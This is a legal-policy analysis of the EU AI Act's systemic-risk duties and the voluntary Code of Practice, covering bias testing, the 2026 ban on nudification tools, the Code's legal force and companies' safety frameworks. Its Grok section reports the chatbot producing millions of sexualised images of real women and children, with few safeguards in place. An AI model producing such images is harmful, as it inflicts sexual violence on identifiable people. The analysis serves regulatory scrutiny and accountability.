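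The amendments also treat the two companies differently on testing for bias. To find bias, a company often needs to know which applicants belong to which group, but data protection law tightly restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin and health. A new Article 4a allows companies to use this information to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. This helps suppliers of high-risk systems meet their duty to look for bias, which will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. For developers of models, the article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

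The developer is therefore allowed to look for the bias but has no specific duty to do so, even though it is best placed to correct the bias at its source. Article 55 can impose that duty, but only if the developer accepts, or the AI Office establishes, that the risk is systemic. Other laws are a good reason to spare the developer tests that a hiring company has already done, but not to exempt it altogether, because none of them requires anyone to check whether one model, or several similar ones, excludes the same people across the whole job market.

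### A list built around AI safety

Hacker and colleagues see the removal of discrimination as part of a pattern. They describe the four named risks as largely traditional concerns of "AI safety", the field that deals mainly with extreme and catastrophic harm. They write that the list hardly mentions fundamental rights, apart from a limited reference under harmful manipulation, and call this a significant gap because large-scale discrimination could threaten society and democratic institutions to a degree comparable with the named risks.

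They acknowledge that discrimination can still be identified through the open search, but they think this indirect route leaves it uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will consider the risk in practice. They also suggest that providers might prefer the shorter list because companies would find the cost of dealing with risks to fundamental rights harder to calculate, even though these risks may be more likely to materialise now and to affect many vulnerable people.

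The drafters do not seem to have answered this criticism directly. The chairs and vice-chairs came closest in their July 2025 statement, where they treated specificity to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition. On that view, the four risks reflect the law rather than a preference for one field of research over another. They also asked the EU to fill some remaining legal gaps, citing whistleblower protection as an example, but did not mention discrimination.

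This reply is partly persuasive because Hacker and colleagues agree that the Act requires specificity, so some of their complaint is about the Act rather than the Code. CDT disagrees with them about the law, and criticised the Code's third draft for reading the Act too narrowly by requiring a causal link between high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk.

Specificity does not fully explain the drafters' choice. They kept harmful manipulation on the list, although small models can also change people's political opinions. The most advanced models are more persuasive, which is a fair reason to treat manipulation and discrimination differently. But when these models make errors, they are also more likely to make the same ones, which increases the risk that every employer will reject the same applicant. The drafters published no comparison of the two risks.

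## Sexual images made without consent and child abuse material

In late 2025 and early 2026, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images that appeared openly on the social network X. Recital 110 of the AI Act includes illegal content among its examples of systemic risk. The European Commission's first draft of the Code left open how to treat child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and the final Code mentions them only as examples for the open search for risks beyond the four it names. Harmful manipulation, one of those four, does not normally cover them, because an image can humiliate one woman without distorting what a large population believes or does.

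### What happened on X

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into X, which Musk also controls. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter a photo of a real person by giving it the photo and a short instruction. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes images in which Grok undressed children or put them in sexualised positions.

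The best estimates of scale come from journalists and a non-profit watchdog, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 200,000 a day, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, which cites the New York Times and the watchdog. The watchdog itself estimated three million images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle, citing the watchdog's research, gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, less than 1% of the three million.

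These figures are counts of images, not victims, and "sexualised" is a wider category than nude or illegal. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be sexualised without showing anything the law treats as intimate. The estimates are good evidence that the practice was enormous, but they do not show how many images broke the law.

X blocked Grok from undressing real people after an international outcry (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). By 27 January, Kroet was calling the image feature "now-modified", and the Commission was looking at other risks linked to Grok.

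Before the scandal, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of the year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A lawsuit claims that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle concludes that the company deliberately removed safeguards or chose not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter. It had therefore committed itself to a search for systemic risks in which both kinds of image were among the examples it had to draw upon.

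### The laws that authorities used

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two duties that X may have breached:

- to assess and mitigate the risks of building Grok into the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being
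- to send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok features with a critical impact on the platform's risks

The Commission also widened an investigation from 2023 into how X recommends content. According to IT-Online, opening formal proceedings ended national DSA regulators' authority over the suspected breaches and allowed the Commission to move towards a finding of non-compliance or accept commitments from X. The investigation was still open in early December.

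Part of the dispute is whether X had to assess Grok at all. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also covers. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, also thinks Grok may well be a related system, partly because users meet it inside X. This reading is more sensible, since a platform could otherwise avoid the duty by giving a built-in feature its own name.

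X's reports covered child sexual abuse material in general. In one, X called it a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk. According to Vergnolle, X understood protecting minors mainly as checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. That approach does not protect a child who has never used X but whose photo someone else uploads.

French and Irish authorities had begun investigations by 16 January, according to a letter to the Commission published by Ireland's Labour Party (2026). Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. EU data protection law is also relevant, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data even if the altered version is not a criminal image.

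### Why the case began under the DSA

All the duties that the Commission cited in January came from the DSA. It could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover began only on 2 August 2026.

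Timing is a good explanation for why the Commission chose the DSA in January. It could act under the DSA at once, while a case under Article 55 could not have led to fines at that point. Timing has not been an obstacle since August, but the DSA was also easier to use for other reasons.

Article 55 applies to particular models, so if a separate image model with modest capabilities made the pictures, that model might not have been in the systemic-risk class. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, xAI has until August 2027 to make it comply. Under the DSA, the Commission needs to know only that Grok was part of X or related to it.

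The preamble to the EU's July 2026 amendments calls the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for AI inside very large platforms, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The preamble also says that authorities should use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Evidence about Grok gathered in the DSA case may therefore be of limited use in a case under the AI Act.

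xAI could not easily turn this arrangement into a defence. The presumption in Recital 118 depends on managing the model's risks under the DSA, and X's reports left Grok out.

### Is this a systemic risk under the AI Act?

The harm is serious enough for the definition of systemic risk. The preamble to the amendments describes intimate images made without consent as sexual violence, and finds that the systems that make them pose a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, three of the interests that Article 3(65) protects. The harm can also spread along the value chain, since any app built on a model that allows such images may offer the same function.

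Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban on AI systems that make such images, called the images "a systemic harm being industrialised by AI", according to a news report carried by Newswav. But the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the argument that this risk meets that requirement is weaker.

"Nudification" apps, which do little except undress people in photos, do not need one of the world's most advanced general-purpose models. Grok was different because of its lack of effective safeguards and its reach, rather than its skill at making images. It was part of a social network, where anyone could request an image and publish it in the same place.

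However, the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse material online, found more than 260 times as many AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024. So steep a rise suggests that better video models contributed. But the foundation blamed nudification apps and subscription platforms as well as video models and AI agents, so the figure does not establish how much of the increase came from the most advanced general-purpose models.

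A signatory could therefore defend either answer for still images, but would find it harder to reject the risk for a leading video model. A provider that released a model with few safeguards to tens of millions of people could hardly justify leaving the risk off its list of candidates.

### The ban that began in December 2026

The EU responded to the spread of such systems by adding two practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that are illegal whatever their benefits. The first involves realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second involves child sexual abuse material as defined in EU criminal law. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

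A company may not put a system on the market if making such material is its intended purpose. It also may not market a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. The second rule is the relevant one for a general assistant like Grok, which has many lawful uses. The preamble suggests safeguards such as filters, training the model to refuse, restrictions on use and ways to detect abuse.

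The safeguards can be adequate without being perfect if they follow the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material. If safeguards had stopped 99% of the images of women that Grok made in those nine days, at least 18,000 would still have got through. Whether that would be adequate is a matter of judgement, and the provider would also have to correct the misuse it observed.

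The ban also binds "deployers" who use a system to make such material. But the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover a teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo, and that case is left to national criminal law. The ban also excludes partly nude images in which intimate parts stay hidden, so it doesn't cover every picture in the estimates for Grok.

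| | Ban in Article 5 | Duty to assess in Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems, however weak or strong | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who must comply | Providers, and deployers who make the material on purpose | Providers of those models |
| Does the risk have to be systemic? | No | Yes |
| What the provider must do | Keep the system off the market unless it has adequate safeguards | Assess the risk and mitigate it |
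| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

A ban rules out the harm from the start, whereas a signatory assessing a risk under the Code decides how much risk is acceptable. But a provider of a general assistant still has to do something like a risk assessment to comply with the ban, because it cannot know which outcomes are foreseeable without examining how people might misuse the system.

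Enforcement has started slowly. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the ban's first day. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. The Commission again used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks. Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

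### Would naming the risk in the Code have helped?

If the Code had named these images as a fifth risk, xAI would have had to test each new model in the systemic-risk class for that risk before release, regardless of how serious xAI considered it. The basic test requires few resources. Testers can give the model photos of adults who have agreed to take part, use varied prompts to ask it to undress them, and count how often it complies. A model that complied as readily as Grok did would have exceeded any serious limit, and the AI Office would have received the results in the Model Report.

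Testing for child abuse material is harder, because a tester who gets a model to produce it may have created an illegal image. The 2026 amendments allow for testing where national law provides a defence, so what a provider can safely do may depend on the country. The capability tiers that the Code requires for named risks would also have suited this risk poorly, because the danger depends less on whether a model can draw a naked body than on whether it refuses to.

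The main argument for relying on other laws is X's record under the DSA. That law already required an assessment and was enforceable with fines, yet X left Grok out of its reports. It seems unlikely that the same group of companies would have taken more care over a voluntary code that nobody could yet enforce with fines. A longer mandatory list might also have led one of the signatories not to sign the Code.

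Other laws reach people and companies that the Code cannot. The ban applies to small nudification apps, the DSA to the platforms and stores that spread them, and criminal law to the person who makes the image. A new child abuse directive, provisionally agreed in June 2026, would make it a crime to design or possess an AI system intended to produce child abuse material. In a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban because the DSA deals mainly with how images spread on platforms, not with how they are made. Vergnolle is less convinced that Europe needed a new provision and asks whether it should have vigorously enforced the existing ones instead.

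For Grok, the second answer is stronger. The company did not need a risk assessment to learn that a tool for editing photos of real people could undress them. A named risk would have helped mainly with a provider that wanted to find the problem. The ban suits finished products better because it requires safeguards without a debate about a model's capabilities or its effect on the Union market.

The ban applies less clearly to a company that publishes only a model, because Article 5 refers to AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as an interface. Once the model is published, anyone can remove its safeguards and build a nudification app on it. Article 55 applies even before anyone builds a system on the model, provided the model is in the systemic-risk class, so a signatory that plans to release a powerful image or video model for download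 still has good reason to assess this risk first.

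## Whether a voluntary code can limit what providers must assess

A company that signs the Code can assess the four named risks, search for others and conclude that none of the others is systemic. If that conclusion is wrong, the company may have broken the Act while following the Code. The Code cannot remove a risk from the Act's scope, but it gives companies practical reasons to feel safe if they keep its commitments.

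### The Act takes precedence

Article 55(1)(b), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". It makes no exception for risks that a code leaves out. The European Parliament and the Council adopted this duty in a regulation, which a code of practice cannot amend. The Act lets the Commission change a few details itself, such as the computation threshold, but not this duty.

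Under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, codes should help identify risks and include assessment methods proportionate to each risk's severity and probability. The drafters could therefore name certain risks and ask for more work on those than on others. But codes should also cover "at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". A code that released providers from part of Article 55(1)(b) would not cover that obligation.

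The Code's text is consistent with this. Its objectives, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The interpretation clause refers doubts about Appendix 1 back to Article 3(65), so a signatory cannot use an ambiguous phrase in the appendix to escape the legal definition. Where the appendix is clear but conflicts with the Act, the clause does not resolve the conflict, and the Act prevails because it is the higher law.

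Equal treatment is another reason to think the Code cannot limit what providers must assess. Article 55(1)(b) imposes the same duty on OpenAI, which signed the Code, as it would on Meta, which refused. If the Code could shorten the list of risks, OpenAI would have a narrower legal duty than Meta because it signed a voluntary document.

### What signatories gain

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other providers, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

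According to Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's copyright rules, the Commission has announced that it will generally place more trust in signatories and focus its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments. It may also reduce a company's fine if the company carried out commitments in line with the Code.

Checking companies against the code's commitments could narrow what they assess without any change in the law. An official will check whether a company carried out the open-ended search for risks beyond the four named in the code. It is harder to judge whether the company recognised every systemic risk, and a company could carry out the search well but still miss some. With limited staff, the AI Office may seldom make that judgement.

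Fines may be reduced for providers that follow the Code, which also shows that a provider can follow it and still infringe the Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, told its clients that compliance had become clearer, but it also quoted the sentence saying that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### No presumption of conformity

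Many summaries overstate the Code's legal force. LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) put a "presumption of conformity" in its headline, and MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* states that signatories gain a "presumption of compliance with the AI Act". Such a presumption would require an authority to accept that a company complies unless there is evidence to the contrary.

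Peukert argues that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) supports him, because it mentions the presumption for European harmonised standards but not for codes. In his view, following a code is evidence of compliance, much like following a code of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation, and the Commission must still judge each case. Peukert helped write part of the Code of Practice, so he had no obvious interest in playing down its legal force.

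The legislators have since confirmed his reading. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it stated in Recital 41 of the amending law that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

The difference matters when a company has decided that a risk is not systemic. If the company had followed a harmonised standard that covered risk identification, the AI Office would first have to rebut the presumption of conformity. Under the Code, the AI Office can immediately examine whether the risk met the definition, and the company has to defend its reasons.

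Even a harmonised standard would protect a company only to the extent that it covered the duty. A standard with tests for cyber offence but nothing on discrimination would create no presumption of conformity on discrimination. No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and Peukert noted that the Commission had not requested one. The wording of Article 55(2) suggests that once one is published, providers can no longer rely on the Code in the same way. The same argument about which risks to name would then arise over the standard.

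### "Approved", "adequate" and "generally valid"

Until July 2026, it was unclear which official decision a code needed before providers could rely on it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces the original wording, which set out two procedures. In the first, the adequacy assessment, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published the result. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure on how to apply a law.

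Article 55(2) requires providers who do not follow an "approved" code to show other adequate means of compliance. Peukert admits that "approved" suggested approval by implementing act, because Article 56 used the same verb for that act. The Commission seemed to take that view too in its questions and answers. But eight days after publishing the Code, it said in its guidelines that an adequacy assessment was enough.

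Peukert thinks the guidelines were right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a supervisory authority first approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may later give it general validity. It is sensible to read the AI Act the same way, because a code then needs only a simple assessment to have a limited legal effect, but a formal act to have a much larger one.

On Peukert's interpretation, a generally valid code would have been the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it, so Meta could no longer have proposed its own method. He would therefore have reserved general validity for a code that had proved itself and had no adequate alternative. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* treats the August 2025 endorsement as giving the Code general validity, but that endorsement was only an adequacy assessment.

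The 2026 amendments removed the power to grant general validity. The Commission now decides whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and Recital 41 confirms that providers should be able to rely on codes that pass this assessment. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which covers companies' representatives in the EU, but must mean Article 55(2).) "Approved" in Article 55(2) therefore almost certainly now means "assessed as adequate".

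Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt "common rules" if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, and those rules may cover the types of systemic risk. Unlike a code, they would bind every provider, so they could make assessing discrimination or large-scale accidents compulsory for all of them. The rules could not exempt providers from assessing any other systemic risk, because a measure that implements Article 55 cannot contradict it.

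### Signing a single chapter

xAI's decision to sign only the Safety and Security chapter raises the question of how much a company may leave out. The Act expressly provides for a different case. Under Article 56(7), providers whose models do not present systemic risk may limit themselves to the Transparency and Copyright chapters.

Peukert finds the Act unclear on whether the three chapters are one code or several, since it uses both the singular and the plural. This matters because following only part of a single code might not count as following it. But the Commission accepted xAI's signature to only part of the Code, and under its guidelines a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits only for that subject. Peukert concludes that there are in effect three codes. He doubts that the issue will ever reach a court, because the companies benefit from the choice and the Commission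 allows it.

The Commission has let companies opt out of chapters of the Code, but a company cannot use this to sign up for the four named risks alone. The chapter that names them also requires companies to look for other systemic risks.

### The adequacy findings of August 2025

The Commission issued Opinion C(2025) 5361 on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties on general-purpose models began. It found that the Code of Practice "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. In a separate assessment, the AI Board also found the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

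On systemic risk, the Commission relied on the commitments to assess, mitigate and document risks before and after release. According to MediaLaws, it also relied on the appendices that explain how to evaluate models and define systemic risks. The Commission noted that signatories must consider how their models will interact with products built on them and affect users, including vulnerable groups. CADE lists the appendices on types of risk among the practical tools that the Commission welcomed.

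Neither account reports a finding that the four named risks are the most serious, or that together they satisfy Article 55. The Commission assessed the Code as a whole, including the open search. This supports the argument that signatories must take the search seriously, because without the search the Code would leave out systemic risks that Article 55(1)(b) plainly covers, and the finding of adequacy would be hard to defend.

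The Commission also accepted that the Code had no key performance indicators, which are agreed measures of how well signatories carry out their commitments. It considered this reasonable at an early stage and encouraged signatories to develop them. For the open search, one indicator could be the share of candidate risks that a company tested before rejecting them. Without an indicator, the AI Office has no common way to tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

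The assessments are weak evidence that anyone independently checked the choice of the four risks. They came three weeks after the final text, and Peukert infers from this that the text already reflected the positions of the Commission, the leading companies and the drafters. CADE reports that the Commission can later reassess the Code's adequacy, and that the AI Office is expected to coordinate updates at least every two years.

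### When a rejected risk causes harm

In an invented case, a signatory assesses the four named risks before releasing a model. It also lists 20 other risks and rejects them all with written reasons. It rejects harm to public health from false medical advice, for example, on the grounds that older models make more medical mistakes, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

Pharmacies and clinics in 12 member states build the model into their advice services. Months later, an update makes it recommend the wrong dose of a common children's medicine in four languages. Several hundred children need hospital treatment before the company withdraws the update.

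If the risk was not systemic, the company has not breached Article 55(1)(b), however serious the harm. Its argument about older models is reasonable. The best reply, as with false answers about elections, is that because this model was so capable, people checked its advice less. The hard question arises if a court accepts that reply and finds that the risk was systemic from the start.

The first argument for a breach is the wording, which required the company to assess and *mitigate* systemic risks. The company did nothing to mitigate this one. Misunderstanding a legal term does not normally release anyone from a legal duty. The company also knew from the Code's objectives that following the Code might not be enough.

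The company has three answers:

- Harm does not prove a breach. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risks, but does not make them guarantee that nothing will go wrong.
- It did assess the risk. It listed it, examined the evidence and recorded a conclusion that other experts might share.
- Article 55(2) invited it to rely on a code that the Commission had found adequate. That invitation would be worth little if a company could follow every step and still be in breach.

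The first answer is right, but it only prevents the Commission from treating the hospital admissions as proof that the assessment was inadequate. The Commission would have to show what a proper assessment would have involved at the time. The second is weaker because the Act defines risk by probability and severity, and deciding whether a risk belongs in a category does not estimate either. The third would be strong if the Code gave a presumption of conformity. But the Code provides only evidence of conformity, so the better view is that a careful signatory can still breach Article 55, though a court might be reluctant to say so.

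The company could also appeal to legitimate expectations, a principle of EU law that lets people rely on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authority. It would point to the adequacy opinion and to the Commission's promise to focus on commitments. But neither contained an assurance about false medical advice, or about any company's decision to reject a risk. According to MediaLaws, the Code does not bind the Commission when it interprets the Act. The principle also does not protect an expectation that an authority will depart from the law.

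The company's position would be stronger if the AI Office had read its reasons before the release and agreed with them in writing. The Office's agreement could not change whether a risk is systemic, but it would make a fine very hard to justify. If the Office had received the reasons and not replied, the company would have gained little, because silence is not a precise assurance.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it infringed the Act intentionally or negligently, so the quality of the provider's written reasons may matter more than its conclusion. The table assumes that the risk was systemic.

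| The company's reasons for rejecting the risk | Did it keep its commitments under the Code? | Did it breach Article 55? | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of its own model, outside research and a record of the doubts | Yes | Arguable | Unlikely |
| A fair legal argument, but no evidence about its own model | Doubtful | Probably | Possible, perhaps reduced |
| Nearly identical paragraphs for all 20 risks | No | Yes | Likely, with little reason to reduce it |

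Rejecting all 20 risks would not prove that the company acted in bad faith, since a model might really pose only the four named risks, but it would give the AI Office good reason to read the explanations closely. Once the company knows about the children, it cannot rely on its old explanation. Repeating the rejection without new evidence would look negligent even if the original decision was careful.

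### The same case without a signature

A company that has not signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. Under Recital 117 of the Act, this is a legitimate choice and not a sign of non-compliance.

A company that has not signed the Code does not have to start from the four named risks. It could apply the definition in Article 3(65) directly and argue that even cyber offence is not a systemic risk of its model, which a signatory can no longer argue. The Commission would be hard to persuade of this for a leading model. The company could also follow the Code's methods without signing. Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* advises providers of models with systemic risk to study the Code for best practice, because they have separate obligations under the Act.

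Suppose the non-signatory carried out the same search as the signatory and rejected false medical advice for the same reasons. Whether it breached Article 55(1)(b) should have the same answer, because the definition and the duty are the same. Its position differs in other ways:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that its method is adequate | Can point to the Commission's finding on the Code | Must justify the method itself |
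| Attention from the AI Office | Mainly on whether it keeps its commitments | Probably more requests for information, in Peukert's account |
| Commitments as a reason for a lower fine | Yes | No commitments under the Code to count |
| Legitimate expectations | Weak, based on general statements about the Code | Weaker, unless the Commission accepted its method |

The last row shows a possible advantage for the non-signatory. If the Commission had examined the non-signatory's method and expressly accepted its reasons for rejecting medical advice as a systemic risk, the non-signatory would have a more specific assurance than any the signatory received from the adequacy opinion.

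If a non-signatory never explains its method, the Commission could argue that the company has breached Article 55(2), whatever risks its model poses. The words "shall demonstrate" require the company to explain its method, but they do not clearly settle who has the burden of proof in proceedings for a fine, where the Commission would normally have to establish the infringement.

### What only the Court of Justice could settle

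The Commission can publish guidelines, and scholars can propose readings, but neither binds the EU's courts. At least four questions need an authoritative answer:

- Does a provider breach Article 55(1)(b) if it follows an adequate code carefully but misjudges whether a risk is systemic?
- Must every systemic risk have a separate effect on the Union market, as the Code's test assumes?
- How much must a non-signatory prove, and how much must the Commission prove against it?
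- Does the Code have enough legal effect for the Court to interpret it?

Peukert would answer yes to the last question, because he believes the adequacy assessment made the Code part of EU law. If he is right, a judge rather than the drafters could decide what the Code's wording means, including what "essential" requires in Appendix 1.2.

A case could reach the Court if a provider appealed a fine imposed by the Commission. A national court could also refer a question, for example if the injured children's families sued the company and the judge needed to know what Article 55 required. Campaign groups would find it harder to challenge the adequacy opinion directly, because EU courts generally review only acts with binding legal effects, and a private applicant must usually show that the act affects it directly.

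Signatories have little reason to challenge in court a list that spares them work. If the AI Office also accepts their reasons for rejecting other risks, the Court may never decide whether those rejections were lawful.

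## What signatories have published about risks outside the four

No clear public example has emerged of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI using the open search to add a systemic risk to the four, or explaining why it rejected one. Publishing those reasons would let outsiders check them. Google has described a search much like the Code's, and several companies test for harms outside the four without calling them systemic.

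### How companies look for further risks

The table's information on Google DeepMind comes from the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its information on the other three companies comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies' safety policies with the Code. Anthropic and xAI have since published newer policies.

| Company and date of policy | Process for finding further risks | Closest to a risk outside the four |
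|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" | Machine learning research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Structured assessment of which capabilities could lead to severe harm | AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No specified step before release, though adversarial testing may reveal unknown threats | Autonomous AI research |
| xAI, August 2025 | No specified process, though xAI was developing more realistic tests | None in the institute's account |

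Google's process follows the Code most closely. Google identifies risks that "could stem from our models", analyses their characteristics and decides which could be significant or severe. It considers the same three kinds of risk source as the Code: what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what its surroundings make possible.

This description is fairly new, since the Future of Life Institute found no formal method for choosing risks in the September 2025 version. But the list of risks did not grow. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, lists stronger security and an earlier warning level for some risks as the main changes. Google also merged two of its risk areas, machine learning research and misalignment. Google says it chose its areas based on "early research" and, in its section on identifying risks, gives no reasons for leaving others out.

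Machine learning research is the best candidate for a fifth risk. Google worries that models that can do this research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which could happen while people still control every model. The Code's definition of loss of control probably doesn't cover that case. Google has set capability levels for machine learning research and conditions for accepting the risk, much as the Code requires for an identified systemic risk. But Google may regard the whole merged area as loss of control, in which case it has not added a fifth risk. The similar categories at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot have come from the open search, because both policies are older than the final Code.

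OpenAI's process is limited in a different way, by its high threshold for harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, it looks for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Article 3(65) requires only a "significant" impact and expressly covers fundamental rights. If a model exposed the private messages of millions of people, the harm might involve no deaths and have no obvious dollar value. A signatory that used OpenAI's threshold for the open search could therefore miss risks that the Act covers.

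Anthropic gave the clearest reason for leaving out a risk when it wrote in its May 2025 policy, quoted by the institute, that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". A signatory could not rely on this reason under the Code, because much of the danger from persuasion now falls under harmful manipulation, which signatories must assess. The Code's precautionary principle also counts against using this reason to leave out other risks.

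Anthropic now keeps its legal compliance separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". According to its announcement, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's AI transparency law and "other regulatory requirements", which presumably include the AI Act. The announcement lists cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but no risk clearly outside the four.

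xAI has moved closer to the Code's wording. It announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). In December, xAI (2025) still divided its framework into two broad categories of risk and referred to California's law. The version of 30 June 2026, a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, cites the Code. In it, xAI (2026) names risk areas including offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and calls them "principal pathways" to severe or systemic harm.

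xAI adds that these harms may affect fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is useful, but it is not an open search. A company that starts from cyber-attacks and asks whose rights they could harm will never arrive at biased hiring. The word "principal" does leave room for other pathways.

Whether a company has published a process for identifying other risks also doesn't reliably indicate whether it has signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta holds workshops with outside experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and designs new assessments if they find any. The institute found no step as concrete in xAI's policy.

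### Tests for harms that companies do not call systemic

Companies also test their models for many harms outside their frameworks for severe risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes evaluations of user wellbeing and honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers several areas of testing, including the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The wellbeing tests could provide evidence about emotional dependence, but running them does not mean that Anthropic has identified dependence as a systemic risk.

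Google separates the two kinds of work more explicitly. According to its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), its content policies cover child safety, sexual content and medical information, while the Frontier Safety Framework covers what the company calls "more nascent risks". Google DeepMind also says that other company practices address risks outside the framework.

When Google decides whether to release a model, the risk counts as acceptable under its framework if the model has reached none of the capability levels. Those levels concern CBRN, cyber-attacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, so a model could reach none of them and still discriminate against older job applicants. The framework would not delay that model's release, though Google's other practices might.

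xAI tested for child sexual abuse material only months before the scandal over Grok's images. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a test of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes, including making or distributing such material. xAI placed this under "abuse potential" and concluded that its safeguards could "curtail a majority of the risk". It rated the model's overall risk of malicious use as low.

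"A majority" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. If a signatory treats child abuse material as a systemic risk, it has to set and justify a limit on the remaining risk. The model card is an example of how a company can test for a serious harm and report the outcome as part of a much broader category. It is not evidence that the test failed, because the images on X may have come from a different model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published after the scandal, keeps malicious use and loss of control as its two main headings, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation.

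Such tests are still useful in the open search for other systemic risks. A signatory could use its bias results to justify deciding that discrimination is not a systemic risk or, if it decides that it is, to set a limit for that risk. An outsider can tell which by asking what result would have stopped the release.

### Why the public record is thin

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office receives the full versions. Signatories may remove details from the published summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one.

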